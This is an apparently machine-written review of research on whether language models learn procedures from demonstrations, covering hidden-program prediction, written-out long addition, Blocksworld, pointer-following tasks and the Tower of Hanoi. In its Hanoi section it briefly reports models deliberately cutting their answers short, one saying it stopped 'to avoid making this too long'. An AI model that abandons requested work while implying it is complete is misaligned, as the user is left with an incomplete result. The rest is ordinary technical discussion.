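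On the bit-by-bit tasks, the posterior itself did worse than random typing, so the results don't show that these models predict worse than random typing. The posterior's average loss, a penalty for giving the actual next symbol a low probability, was 2.65 bits, against 1.59 for random typing. Its loss was higher because Ozelim and Zenil chose equal numbers of outputs of each length from three to eight bits, whereas the posterior gives much of its probability to shorter ones. After two bits, it gave an average probability of 82% that the output was over, although every output in the sample had at least three. A model that correctly gave a third bit a high probability therefore lost points.

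Predictions about the end of the output account for 89% of the mismatch on these tasks. When Ozelim and Zenil scored only the choice between 0 and 1, the mismatch was much smaller, though 69 of 80 runs still did worse than random typing by this standard. Their finding that larger and newer models come no closer to the posterior depends almost entirely on the end symbol. On the hidden-program tasks, which do not involve that symbol, examples brought models closer. Only one of the 81 runs scored above 0.5 over all prompts, but 25 did on prompts with at least seven examples.

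### What the models did not know

The ideal predictor starts with a complete description of F, the weights and the limits on program length and running time. The models are told only that there is "a fixed hidden program", which makes some of F's behaviour hard to guess. For example, blank cells hold 0, so the inputs 1, 10 and 100 produce the same tape, and an unmirrored program gives the same output for all three. Someone who took "program" to mean an ordinary string function, such as reversal, would reasonably expect different outputs.

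A gap between a model and the ideal predictor can therefore come from poor learning or from different assumptions about what programs are like, so it does not prove that the model is irrational. Ozelim and Zenil call for a test that describes the machine in the prompt but have not run one.

The choice of machine also affects the posterior. A program that is short on one machine may be longer on another, by as much as the length of a program that translates between them. This difference hardly matters for long programs, but the longest programs here are only 37 bits, and a translator could easily be that long. Ozelim and Zenil recalculated the posterior with programs of up to 13 instructions instead of six, and the models' ranking on the hidden-program tasks barely changed, but both calculations used the same machine.

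A six-instruction program can contain a short loop but can't do much bookkeeping. F-ICL therefore measures how well models identify a small procedure from examples. It can't show whether they could carry out a long one, such as closing ten nested blocks.

### Little time to reason

The models also had to answer with little or no reasoning. For open models that normally reason first, the testing software supplied an empty reasoning section, so the next token was the answer. GPT-5.1 through 5.6 ran with reasoning turned off because OpenAI provides token probabilities only in that mode. Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 ran at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a budget of 128 reasoning tokens. The learning curves therefore probably underestimate what these models could infer with more reasoning.

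When one variation of the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, four of five open models matched the posterior less closely, by up to 0.136 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the fifth matched it equally well. This is little evidence about whether reasoning helps a model find the program, because the score measures probabilities rather than correct answers. The software also read those probabilities from the next character, where a model that had just started to reason would not yet have written its answer.

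An earlier study, *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025), did find that reasoning models were worse at inferring rules. Eight models were given short transcripts of chess, poker, dice games and blackjack with secretly altered rules, and asked to state the rules. In chess, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 identified one of the altered rules 55% to 65% of the time, while the reasoning models stayed below 25%. The two groups were not well matched, though, because the DeepSeek-R1 version tested had 32 billion weights, a small fraction of DeepSeek-V3's size.

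More recent reasoning models do benefit from examples. In *MatheMagic* (2025), which tests arithmetic with altered rules, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano improved steadily up to about 32 examples. The older Qwen2.5-72B had more trouble inferring the rule from examples than applying it. On questions where ordinary arithmetic gives the wrong answer, it scored 44.1% with 512 examples and 81.7% with the rule stated and no examples.

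Other systems take over part of that search. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), a language model assigns initial probabilities to candidate Python programs. A separate procedure then updates these probabilities after each example, much as F-ICL's ideal predictor does, and chooses which input to try next. On the CodeARC benchmark, this improved accuracy for most of the language models tested, by up to 22 percentage points over an agent that relied on the model alone. It also needed up to 10.5 fewer examples. The result doesn't show whether updating the probabilities or choosing the inputs helped more.

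An agent can also eliminate candidate programs by running them on the examples, whereas a model that answers at once has to rule them out without running anything. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that write and test programs for ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden transformation. The agents scored 87.22 out of 100 with an open model on limited hardware. Frieder credits many design choices together, so the contribution of testing alone is unknown.

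## Long addition with every step written out

The models in F-ICL had to infer a hidden program from its inputs and outputs, but a demonstration can also include every step of the procedure. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (Zhou, Nova and colleagues, 2022) used such demonstrations for arithmetic and produced the strongest early evidence that demonstrations can teach a global procedure. It tested OpenAI's code-davinci-002, so its scores are dated, but the design of its experiments is still relevant.

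Addition is global because a carry can travel the whole length of a number. The sum 5554 + 4445 is 9999, while 5554 + 4446 is 10000, so changing the last digit of the second number changes every digit of the answer. People handle this by working from right to left. A language model writes its answer from left to right and has to choose the first digit before it has worked out the carries that affect it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) traces many addition errors to this mismatch. If the model writes out the steps first, it can add the columns from right to left and then copy down the answer.

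### One sum, four demonstrations

A demonstration of 182 + 376 can take at least four forms. The shortest gives only the answer:

```
182+376= 558
```

A loose rationale, of the kind a model writes when told to think step by step, splits the sum into easier ones:

```
182+376 = 182+300+76 = 482+76 = 558
```

This is correct, but it doesn't show how to add 482 and 76, or how to split a number with 19 digits.

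The third form is a scratchpad, which Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, introduced for training models. Each line has the digits still to be added, then the answer so far and the carry, C:

```
1 8 2 + 3 7 6 , C: 0
1 8 + 3 7 , 8 C: 0
1 + 3 , 5 8 C: 1
, 5 5 8 C: 0
5 5 8
```

Zhou and colleagues call the fourth form an algorithmic prompt. It spells out every calculation (the notation here is simplified):

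```
[1,8,2] and [3,7,6], carry 0.
2+6+0=8, 8<10, last digit 8. Answer [8]. (8-8)/10=0, carry 0.
[1,8] and [3,7], carry 0.
8+7+0=15, 15>10, last digit 5. Answer [5,8]. (15-5)/10=1, carry 1.
[1] and [3], carry 1.
1+3+1=5, 5<10, last digit 5. Answer [5,5,8]. (5-5)/10=0, carry 0.
No digits left, carry 0. Final answer [5,5,8].
```

In the scratchpad, the carry becomes 1 after the column with 8 and 7 and returns to 0 after the next column, but nothing explains why. The intended rule is that a column carries when its sum is 10 or more. The same three columns also fit a rule that carries only from 12 upwards, or one that carries when exactly one of the two digits is odd. Both would get 5 + 5 wrong. (The paper's own example of a mistaken rule, a carry whenever both digits are even, doesn't fit this sum, because 2 and 6 produce no carry.)

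The explicit version specifies the carry with a formula. If a column adds up to s, the last digit of s is subtracted from s, and the carry is the difference divided by 10. This gives 0 for a sum of 9 and 1 for a sum of 10, regardless of the column's digits or position.

But ambiguity can't be the whole problem with the scratchpad, because a careful learner could have worked out the carry rule from the demonstrations, which were 128 + 367, 9980 + 29 and 802 + 7145. In 9980 + 29, the column 0 + 9 does not carry and the next one, 8 + 2, does, which excludes both of the mistaken rules above. The model may have failed to infer the carry rule, or it may have been unable to add two digits and a carry without writing down the sum.

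A further test suggests that stating the rule itself matters. Zhou and colleagues removed the equations that derive the carry from each column sum, but kept the sums in the explicit demonstrations. Accuracy clearly fell, although finding the carry from a sum such as 15 takes hardly any calculation.

### Sums four times as long as the demonstrations

Each addition prompt contained the same three sums, whose answers had at most five digits. The 2,000 test questions had answers of 2 to 19 digits, spread roughly evenly across those lengths. Beyond 19 digits, the explicit steps no longer fitted into the model's 8,000-token context.

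With explicit steps, accuracy stayed close to perfect for most of the range. The counts in the paper's error analysis imply about 78 wrong answers, or 96% accuracy overall. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew when the demonstrations gave only answers or loose rationales, or when the prompt explained long addition in general terms without a solved sum. The bare scratchpad did extremely badly, but a more detailed one that also showed the column sums worked for some sums longer than those in the demonstrations.

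Zhou and colleagues wrote similar demonstrations for three other tasks. The table gives the results at the length they chose for comparison, which for addition, subtraction and multiplication was the longest that fitted. The last column is the baseline's error rate divided by the explicit prompt's. Zhou and colleagues round these ratios to about 9, 2, 5 and 10.

| Task | Longest demonstration | Test length | Best baseline | Explicit steps | Errors divided by |
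|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5 digits | 19 digits | 9.5% | 90.5% | 9.5 |
| Subtraction | 5 | 14 | 16.7% | 65.6% | 2.4 |
| Multiplication | 6 | 7 | 5.5% | 79.7% | 4.7 |
| Parity | 8 | 20 | 50.0% | 95.0% | 10 |

These results vary in how strongly they support a general procedure. The multiplication answers were only one digit longer than those in the demonstrations, and one of the two numbers was always below 1,000. The tenfold reduction for parity is relative to guessing, not to another prompt. But the explicit parity prompt still achieved about 80% accuracy on lists of 30 digits, while answer-only and scratchpad prompts had fallen to chance by about five digits.

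An explicit prompt is also much longer than an ordinary few-shot prompt, and the extra length alone could have helped. To check this, Zhou and colleagues added examples to an answer-only prompt for addition and subtraction until it was as long as the explicit one. The longer answer-only prompt did no better than one with six examples.

The model's remaining addition errors came mainly from keeping track of the digits rather than adding them. In its 78 wrong answers, it never miscalculated a column sum and got a new carry wrong only four times. In more than half, it miscopied the digits of the second number that it had yet to add. Most errors came in the early steps, when the lists of remaining digits were longest. The format made tracking easier by repeating the remaining digits on every line, so that the model always took the last one. Accuracy dropped when the model had to find the right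 digit by its position in the full number.

### Errors in the demonstrations

A model that can already add might use the demonstrations only as a layout and supply the arithmetic from memory. To test this, Zhou and colleagues changed a digit in the column equations and left the rest of the solution correct:

```
Correct:    8+7+0=15, 15>10, last digit 5
Corrupted:  8+6+0=15, 15>10, last digit 5
```

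Accuracy fell only slightly when a minority of the steps had such errors, and the model could still infer the rule from the correct steps, but accuracy dropped to nearly zero when every step had an error. The content of the demonstrations was therefore essential in this task, whereas random labels had barely affected accuracy in the classification tasks of Min and colleagues.

The corrupted prompts show that the model didn't rely only on the addition it had learned in training. They don't alone prove that it followed the demonstrated rule, because a false equation on every line could have disrupted its answers. A better test would demonstrate a consistent but unusual rule, such as carrying at 8 instead of 10, and check whether the answers followed it.

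The solutions the model wrote with the correct prompt are better evidence that it followed the steps. Whenever its final answer was right, all the intermediate steps were right too. A model that added from memory instead of using the steps it wrote would sometimes have reached the right answer after a faulty step.

The model still relied on word meanings it had learned in training to interpret the demonstrated steps. Accuracy fell a little when Zhou and colleagues removed most of the ordinary language and kept the calculations, with programming terms such as "Len" for length and "Max" for maximum. It fell further when they replaced these terms with meaningless ones, and considerably more when they used misleading ones, such as "Min" for the maximum.

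### Training on steps and prompting with them

Nye and colleagues had successfully used the scratchpad that failed as a prompt as training data. They fine-tuned models with up to a billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits. On numbers with nine or ten digits, models trained only on answers failed completely, while larger models trained on scratchpads did steadily better than smaller ones. Training on so many examples can teach a model the carry rule, which it would have to guess from three demonstrations.

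Few-shot scratchpads did help in some of their other tests. With four demonstrations, a model with 137 billion weights evaluated 20.1% of polynomials correctly using a scratchpad and 8.8% without one. In a test of predicting what short Python programs return, three demonstrations with line-by-line traces raised accuracy from 11% to 26.5%. That gain depended on lenient scoring, because the model kept using the variable name from inside the program instead of the one the scorer expected. Under the original criterion, its accuracy was roughly zero. The demonstrations helped with the procedure but didn't convey a detail of the format, which is the reverse of what usually happens with word problems.

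In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that training did not guarantee a general procedure either. They fine-tuned versions of Google's LaMDA model, with 244 million to 64 billion weights, on the parity of strings with 10 to 21 bits. All sizes did well at those lengths and failed on longer strings. In another test, every string had 30 bits, and the models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones. Accuracy was 100% within that range and no better than guessing outside it. They conclude that the models had learned to count all the ones at once and link particular counts to answers, instead of updating a running parity.

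Fine-tuned models still made mistakes on longer strings when they wrote out the running parity. They made mistakes even in the first few steps, which were no different from steps in their training data. Apparently they had not learned to find the relevant bit in a string of unfamiliar length.

Prompting worked better. Anil and colleagues turned parity into the coin puzzle and gave LaMDA a few short solutions that showed which side was up after each person's turn. The largest model could then write solutions for up to 20 people. In Wei and colleagues' version, the steps were instead to count the flips and check whether the total was odd.

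Anil and colleagues describe the accuracy at 20 flips as "highly nontrivial", while Zhou and colleagues place it below the 50% expected from guessing. Whichever is right, the model could follow a pattern of steps from a few solved examples and continue it well beyond the demonstrated length, which it had not done after fine-tuning.

### Combining procedures

To be useful, a procedure has to work alongside others. Zhou and colleagues first put two addition examples and four subtraction examples into one prompt. Addition accuracy hardly changed. Subtraction accuracy fell when they removed the addition examples, but recovered when they replaced them with two more subtraction examples. An addition example thus helped with subtraction about as much as another subtraction example did, presumably because the two procedures share most of their steps. The prompt took some effort to write, since the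 best results required examples of every combination of positive and negative numbers.

The model could also build on a demonstrated procedure. One prompt contained two ordinary additions, one sum of three numbers, and one multiplication rewritten as repeated addition. With this prompt, the model added longer lists of numbers and solved larger multiplications far better than it did without the ordinary additions. This comparison covers only the questions whose solutions fit within the token limit.

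The addition procedure interfered with general reasoning when the two were combined. Zhou and colleagues selected 108 GSM8K problems that need only addition and inserted the full procedure into two of the prompt's eight worked solutions. A marker at the start of each answer indicated whether the model should write out its additions in full or do them directly. The model became much worse at working out what to add when the marker called for full additions. When it called for direct addition, accuracy hardly changed, even though the prompt still contained the long additions. The interference therefore came mainly from writing the procedure in the middle of a solution rather than from having it in the prompt. Asking the model for a short plan first recovered some of the loss.

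A better remedy was to divide the work between two copies of the model. One reasoned about the problem and sent each sum to the other, whose prompt contained only the addition demonstrations. On about 50 problems with larger numbers, this changed the results as follows:

| | One model | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Additions calculated correctly | 61.9% | 98.4% |
| Problems set up correctly | 70.6% | 57.7% |
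| Final answers correct | 27.4% | 55.8% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall in the second row to further interference from the special markers that the first copy had to write. With so few problems, the fall could also be due to chance. In *Teaching language models to reason algorithmically*, Zhou and Sedghi (2023) later gave the overall gain as 2.3 times, slightly more than the doubling in these figures.

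### Do newer models need the demonstrations?

Newer models still make mistakes in long addition when they don't write out the steps. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models to give only the sum of two numbers with up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell substantially as the numbers grew, and none of the other prompt wordings they tried helped significantly.

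Two kinds of mistake accounted for 63% to 92% of the errors made by those three models. In one, the model added the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. In the other, it carried from a column that added up to 9 or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. These models presumably know that a column carries from 10, so they probably make the second mistake when applying the rule. A demonstration that spells out the carry formula would help them mainly by getting them to write out the column sums.

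Models show the same weakness in other arithmetic. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, found that GPT-5.2, when it answered directly, gave the wrong parity for 11000 and calculated 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that without written reasoning, most models multiply three-digit numbers correctly more than 90% of the time, but even frontier models cannot multiply five-digit numbers.

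Reasoning models can write out the steps without an example, and for models like GPT-5 those steps still matter a great deal. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared GPT-5 at its minimal and maximal reasoning settings. Accuracy rose from 76.6% to 98.4% in addition and from 14.2% to 97.8% in multiplication. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved less, from 82.2% to 91.0% in addition and from 20.6% to 42.2% in multiplication.

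Training can make these self-written steps more useful. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B on sums of numbers with two to six digits. Only the last version, which had gone through reinforcement learning, was significantly more accurate when it wrote out steps, by 6.2 percentage points. The two earlier versions answered more accurately when Dalton gave them the last version's steps than when they wrote their own, so they could already use good steps but were worse at producing them. On six-digit sums, however, the last version often never stopped writing.

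A procedure supplied in the prompt helps some newer models only a little. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave five models the addition rule as a short recursive program with one worked example, and asked them to record the state after each column. With this prompt and its built-in reasoning turned off, Qwen3-32B got 39% of 35-digit sums right, compared with 26% when asked for the answer alone and 14% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The other four models almost always did better without the program.

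Qwen3-32B's correct answers rarely came from the steps it wrote, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues had found. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its final recorded state. It removed the used digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps, but its carries were right only about half the time, roughly the accuracy it would get by always writing the same carry. In one case, it recorded a row of zeros as the answer so far and then gave the correct sum.

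The format probably explains much of this difference. The program calculates each column's sum, but the models had to record only the remaining digits, the carry and the answer so far in each state. The bare scratchpad contains the same information, and it had also failed as a prompt for code-davinci-002. Barman and colleagues therefore didn't test whether fully explicit steps would work with newer models.

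Long procedures remain difficult for models even when every operation is specified. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models numbered lists of simple calculations, each using earlier results, and told them to show their work. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Among models that showed their steps, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% to 28%. Some of the lists multiply or divide repeatedly, which can produce unwieldy numbers, so the decline reflects harder arithmetic as well as difficulty keeping track of the steps. But many outputs also skipped steps or contained no final answer.

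Developers who need reliable long addition have alternatives to demonstrations. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained two kinds of non-transformer network on written-out additions of five-digit numbers, and both then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) uses similarly detailed steps to train language models in multiplication. A simpler option is to let the model run code. When Bie and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it usually calculated the sum with a few lines of Python and avoided most of its earlier errors. The few remaining errors occurred when the model didn't run any code or miscopied the result.

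## Stacking blocks and following pointers

Written-out steps let a 2022 model add numbers almost four times as long as those in its demonstrations. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports much less success with a block-stacking puzzle. Demonstrating solution procedures to three non-reasoning models helped mainly on problems that closely resembled the demonstrations.

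### Blocksworld

The puzzle, called Blocksworld, is a standard test for planning software. A hand moves one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing stands on it. The solver has to list the actions that turn one arrangement into another. This small instance comes from a prompt in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026):

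```
Start: b1 on b4, b4 on b2; b2 and b3 on the table
Goal:  b4 on b3, b2 on b1

1. unstack b1 from b4      2. put down b1
3. unstack b4 from b2      4. stack b4 on b3
5. pick up b2              6. stack b2 on b1
```

One method that solves every such problem is to put all the blocks on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. Here it takes eight actions instead of six, because b4 goes to the table before it goes onto b3.

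In the easiest problems, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. If the goal is A on B and B on C, the plan is to pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A and stack it on B. A solver who follows the order of the wording and puts A on B first cannot then pick up B, because A is on top of it. A tower of n blocks takes 2(n − 1) actions, and the only difficulty is choosing the right block each time.

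Stechly and colleagues wrote a series of prompts that ranged from advice for any problem to a recipe for one narrow kind of tower:

| Prompt | What it conveys | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | No procedure | Any problem |
| Progression proof | For each action, the state before it, why the rules allow it, and the state after it | Any planning problem |
| Universal algorithm | Unstack everything, then rebuild | Any Blocksworld problem |
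| Stacking | Build one tower from the bottom up | Problems that start with all blocks on the table |
| Lexicographic stacking | The same, with the blocks always in one fixed order | A small subset of those problems |

Stechly and colleagues tested the prompts on 261 of the easiest problems. With the stacking prompt, the three models solved 24.5%, 40.6% and 59.3% of them, although anyone who understood the demonstrated procedure could solve them all. The researchers report meaningful gains only from prompts this specific to one class of problem. These gains shrank quickly when the requested tower was taller than those in the demonstrations. The models failed in similar ways on larger versions of three tasks from earlier chain-of-thought papers. The researchers conclude that the models had not learned a general procedure from the examples.

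A decline with height is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it may seem, because occasional slips could also cause it. A model that follows the right procedure but gets 2% of its actions wrong would correctly build 92% of three-block towers but only 46% of 20-block towers, which need 38 actions. The dependence on specific prompts is harder to explain this way, because the universal algorithm also solves the easiest problems, where it has nothing to unstack and only has to build the tower.

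Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) had offered a more general account of such failures in *Faith and Fate*. They broke tasks such as multiplication into graphs of small steps and tested models zero-shot, few-shot and after fine-tuning. Accuracy fell steeply as the numbers got longer, even when the examples showed the working. They argue that a model succeeds when it can match parts of a calculation to parts it saw in training, and fails when it has to combine them in an unfamiliar way. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and models often got such digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong. On this account, a demonstration can help a model use calculations familiar from training, but can't teach it to combine them in new ways.

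### Following pointers

Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, designed tasks to test exactly that joining. In the one they call PEN, the model gets a row of words and has to jump from word to word:

```
ab xy nb3ac xy2wv fq0zz xy5wv ab4fq wv7ql rt8gt ry4up ac3rt wv5ql
```

The last two letters of each word point to the word that starts with them. The model follows these pointers from the first word, but writes down only the right-hand neighbour of each word it visits:

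| Current word | Why | Neighbour to write down |
|---|---|---|
| ab | First in the row | xy |
| ab4fq | Starts with "ab" | wv7ql |
| fq0zz | Starts with "fq" | xy5wv |

No word starts with "zz", so the answer is `xy wv7ql xy5wv`. The neighbours also have pointers, so a model that follows "xy" instead of "ab" reaches xy5wv or xy2wv and gets the wrong order.

The task combines three operations: finding a word's left neighbour, finding the word that matches a pointer, and finding a word's right neighbour. After writing "wv7ql", for example, a model must check that word's left neighbour to see which pointer comes next. Each operation also occurs in a simpler sub-task. Copying a row in order requires finding right neighbours, copying it backwards requires finding left neighbours, and plain pointer-following requires finding matches.

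The second task, PERM, has no neighbours. The model follows the pointers, then lists the visited words in reverse order. It also labels each word with the number of jumps so far multiplied by the number of those jumps that went left.

Thomm and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro eight examples, then added more and more help. The table shows GPT-4's results, where "steps" is the share of correct jumps and "answers" is the share of fully correct answers.

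| Prompt | PEN, steps | PEN, answers | PERM, steps | PERM, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight examples, answers only | 4% | 0% | 37% | 6% |
| With a description of the task | 4% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| With a request to reason step by step | 14% | 0% | 74% | 8% |
| With worked steps in the examples | 23% | 0% | 96% | 14% |
| With worked steps arranged by sub-task | 14% | 0% | 95% | 42% |

Gemini-Pro also scored 0% on PEN with every prompt and at most 9% on PERM. Giving the models 32 answer-only examples instead of eight didn't improve accuracy on either task.

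Full-answer accuracy is a harsh measure here. The PEN answers in the printed prompt have 11 to 16 words, so a model that got 95% of its steps right would still complete only about half of the rows. GPT-4 got only 23% of its steps right. Removing the traps raised this to 39%, but GPT-4 still never completed a row.

The PERM results are more favourable to demonstrations than the paper's conclusion that in-context learning with few examples is unreliable and fails to combine sub-tasks. With worked steps, GPT-4 followed the pointers almost perfectly. Most of its remaining errors came from the counting, where it had trouble telling whether a jump went left or right. In the most successful prompt, the demonstrations first numbered all the words, so the model only had to compare two numbers, and accuracy rose from 14% to 42%. Thomm and colleagues discount this result because the model was executing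 an algorithm they had written by hand instead of composing one itself. Their objection is fair if the question is whether models can compose, but the result also means that a demonstration can supply part of a global procedure when it makes each step simple enough, as in long addition.

GPT-4 did little better when it could write and run code. Given one example and a description, it solved 19% of the PEN problems. In 20 attempts that were examined more closely, the code always ran, but the model never tested it on the solved example in the prompt, a test that would have exposed a faulty program.

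The reasoning model o1-preview did far better, and its results show unusually clearly how much the examples and the description each contributed. With answer-only examples, it scored 0% on PEN and 10% on PERM. Adding a description of the procedure and a request to reason raised these scores to 70% and 71%. Adding worked steps to the examples raised them further, to 85% and 90%, and cut the average solution time on PEN from 77 seconds to 41. This is one of the few cases in which worked demonstrations clearly helped a reasoning model. Here the same procedure fitted every row, whereas the reasoning models that lost accuracy on competition problems had to adapt solutions to different problems.

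The answer-only examples contained useful information. Thomm and colleagues wrote a simple search program with the three operations built in, and it found the whole PEN procedure from a single example. A language model has to consider many more possible rules, and o1-preview evidently did not find the right one.

Training on the sub-tasks didn't make the combination easy either. Thomm and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on 200,000 sub-task examples and 100,000 PEN examples. It scored 91% to 100% on the sub-tasks and 0% on PEN. With 500,000 PEN examples, it reached 93% on PEN. A model trained on the same number of PEN examples without the sub-tasks reached 74%, so the sub-tasks may have helped a little, but the advantage was gone at 750,000 examples.

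### Stating the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi

A description of the procedure made a large difference to o1-preview, but not to the models in a much-disputed experiment from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, disks of different sizes start on the first of three pegs, and the solver has to move them all to the third, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

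The usual recursive algorithm moves n disks by first moving the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, and finally the n − 1 disks on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached almost zero. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm into the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, accuracy collapsed at roughly the same size. Stating this famous algorithm may have added nothing because the models already knew it, but the result was the same for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue pieces swap sides.

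This experiment tested an instruction, not a demonstration. The standard Hanoi prompt already contained one, a solved puzzle with three disks:

```
moves = [[1,0,2], [2,0,1], [1,2,1], [3,0,2], [1,1,0], [2,1,2], [1,0,2]]
```

Each triple gives the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. The list shows the answer format and one correct solution, but not the recursion or where the disks are after each move. Shojaee and colleagues did not compare prompts with and without the list, so their results don't show whether it helped.

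*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued in reply that the models had failed at writing out the moves rather than at reasoning. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so an output limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at most. Models also cut their answers short deliberately, and one wrote that the pattern continues but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, although the number of trials was small.

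Length limits cannot explain the collapse at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well before they reached those limits. Writing the program is also a different task from listing the moves, because a model can recall a few lines of well-known code without being able to keep track of the disks through 255 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues answered that the models usually made a wrong move long before the end, at around move 40 with eight disks and within the first 100 moves with ten. A constant error rate does not fit these results well, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. Random sampling does not explain the errors either, since DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with sampling and none when it always took the most probable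 token.

Two further experiments tested the length explanation. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens per answer, and no answer reached the limit. This rules out truncation, but not the possibility that a model stopped early. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at about eight disks. Output length is therefore at most part of the cause, although resuming midway adds a difficulty because the model has to work out from the position alone which part of the recursion comes next.

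Lawsen's other objection, that some of the puzzles had no solution, was plainly right. In another puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. Shojaee and colleagues had included unsolvable versions, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but have since dropped them. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably brought 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. With the larger boat, the same simple pattern of crossings works for any number of pairs. Evidently, a long solution is manageable when it repeats a pattern that needs little memory.

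### Reasoning models on Blocksworld

Newer models are much better at Blocksworld. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 45 new problems with 5 to 477 blocks and one attempt at each. In a second version of the problems, they replaced all the names, including those of the actions, with random strings.

| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
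|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Best conventional planner | 29 | 29 |

Only the first two models in the table are not reasoning models. Any valid plan counted, even a needlessly long one. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem on ordinary hardware. The random names don't completely rule out memory, because Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised Blocksworld from the structure of the rules.

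The two solved examples in the prompt came from other planning problems, one about a robot gripper and one about deliveries, so they could show what a plan looks like but not how to stack blocks. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. Stechly and colleagues had demonstrated this universal algorithm to earlier models with little success, but Gemini used it without a demonstration.

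Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, did include a Blocksworld example, the four-block instance shown earlier, which lists six actions and no reasoning. In one series of tests, Gemini 3 Pro had to collect one block from each of many towers and stack them all in a given order. It found the shortest possible plan for some problems with more than 100 blocks to collect. When the same problems were presented as operations on an abstract graph, without mentioning blocks or stacking, the model began to fail at around 90 blocks and failed consistently above 150.

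Their own figures contradict their description of a model that either finds the shortest plan or fails completely. In this series, 58% of the plans were valid and only 21% were the shortest possible, so almost two-thirds of the valid plans were longer than necessary. When each tower held two of the required blocks, the share of valid plans stayed about the same, but only 10% were the shortest possible.

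Gemini 3 Pro's success depended on writing out its work. It used about 47 reasoning tokens per action in the shortest plan, regardless of that plan's length, which is consistent with theoretical limits on how much a model can compute per token. Summaries of its reasoning show it listing the blocks above each one it needs and then removing them in order. The four-block example contains no such list, so the model must have supplied that step itself. Bohnet and colleagues report no run without the example, so it is unclear whether the example contributed anything beyond the format of the plan.

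## Tracking hidden maps and changing states

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, September 2026) is the main recent evidence that demonstrations can help with global structure. Its experiments vary the number of demonstrations from 0 to 32 in a task that requires a model to work out a hidden map.

### A map of fruit

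Each map is a grid with a fruit in every cell. This one underlies the sample prompt in the paper, which counts cucumbers as fruit:

```
prune    plum      tomato      ?
pear     berry     cucumber    banana
lemon    lime      cherry      fig
peach    citrus    apple       strawberry
```

The model never sees the grid. It sees only a random walk, a list of 48 to 80 fruits in which each one is a neighbour of the one before. (The question mark stands for a cell that this walk never reached.) Part of the walk reads:

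```
berry, lime, cherry, fig, cherry, cucumber, berry
```

Six pairs then define the move, and the model must complete a seventh:

```
prune → tomato     lemon → cherry     peach → apple
berry → banana     lime → fig         citrus → strawberry
pear →
```

Every pair goes two cells to the right. The prompt can't simply describe this as "two steps to the right", because the walk fits a rotated or mirrored map equally well.

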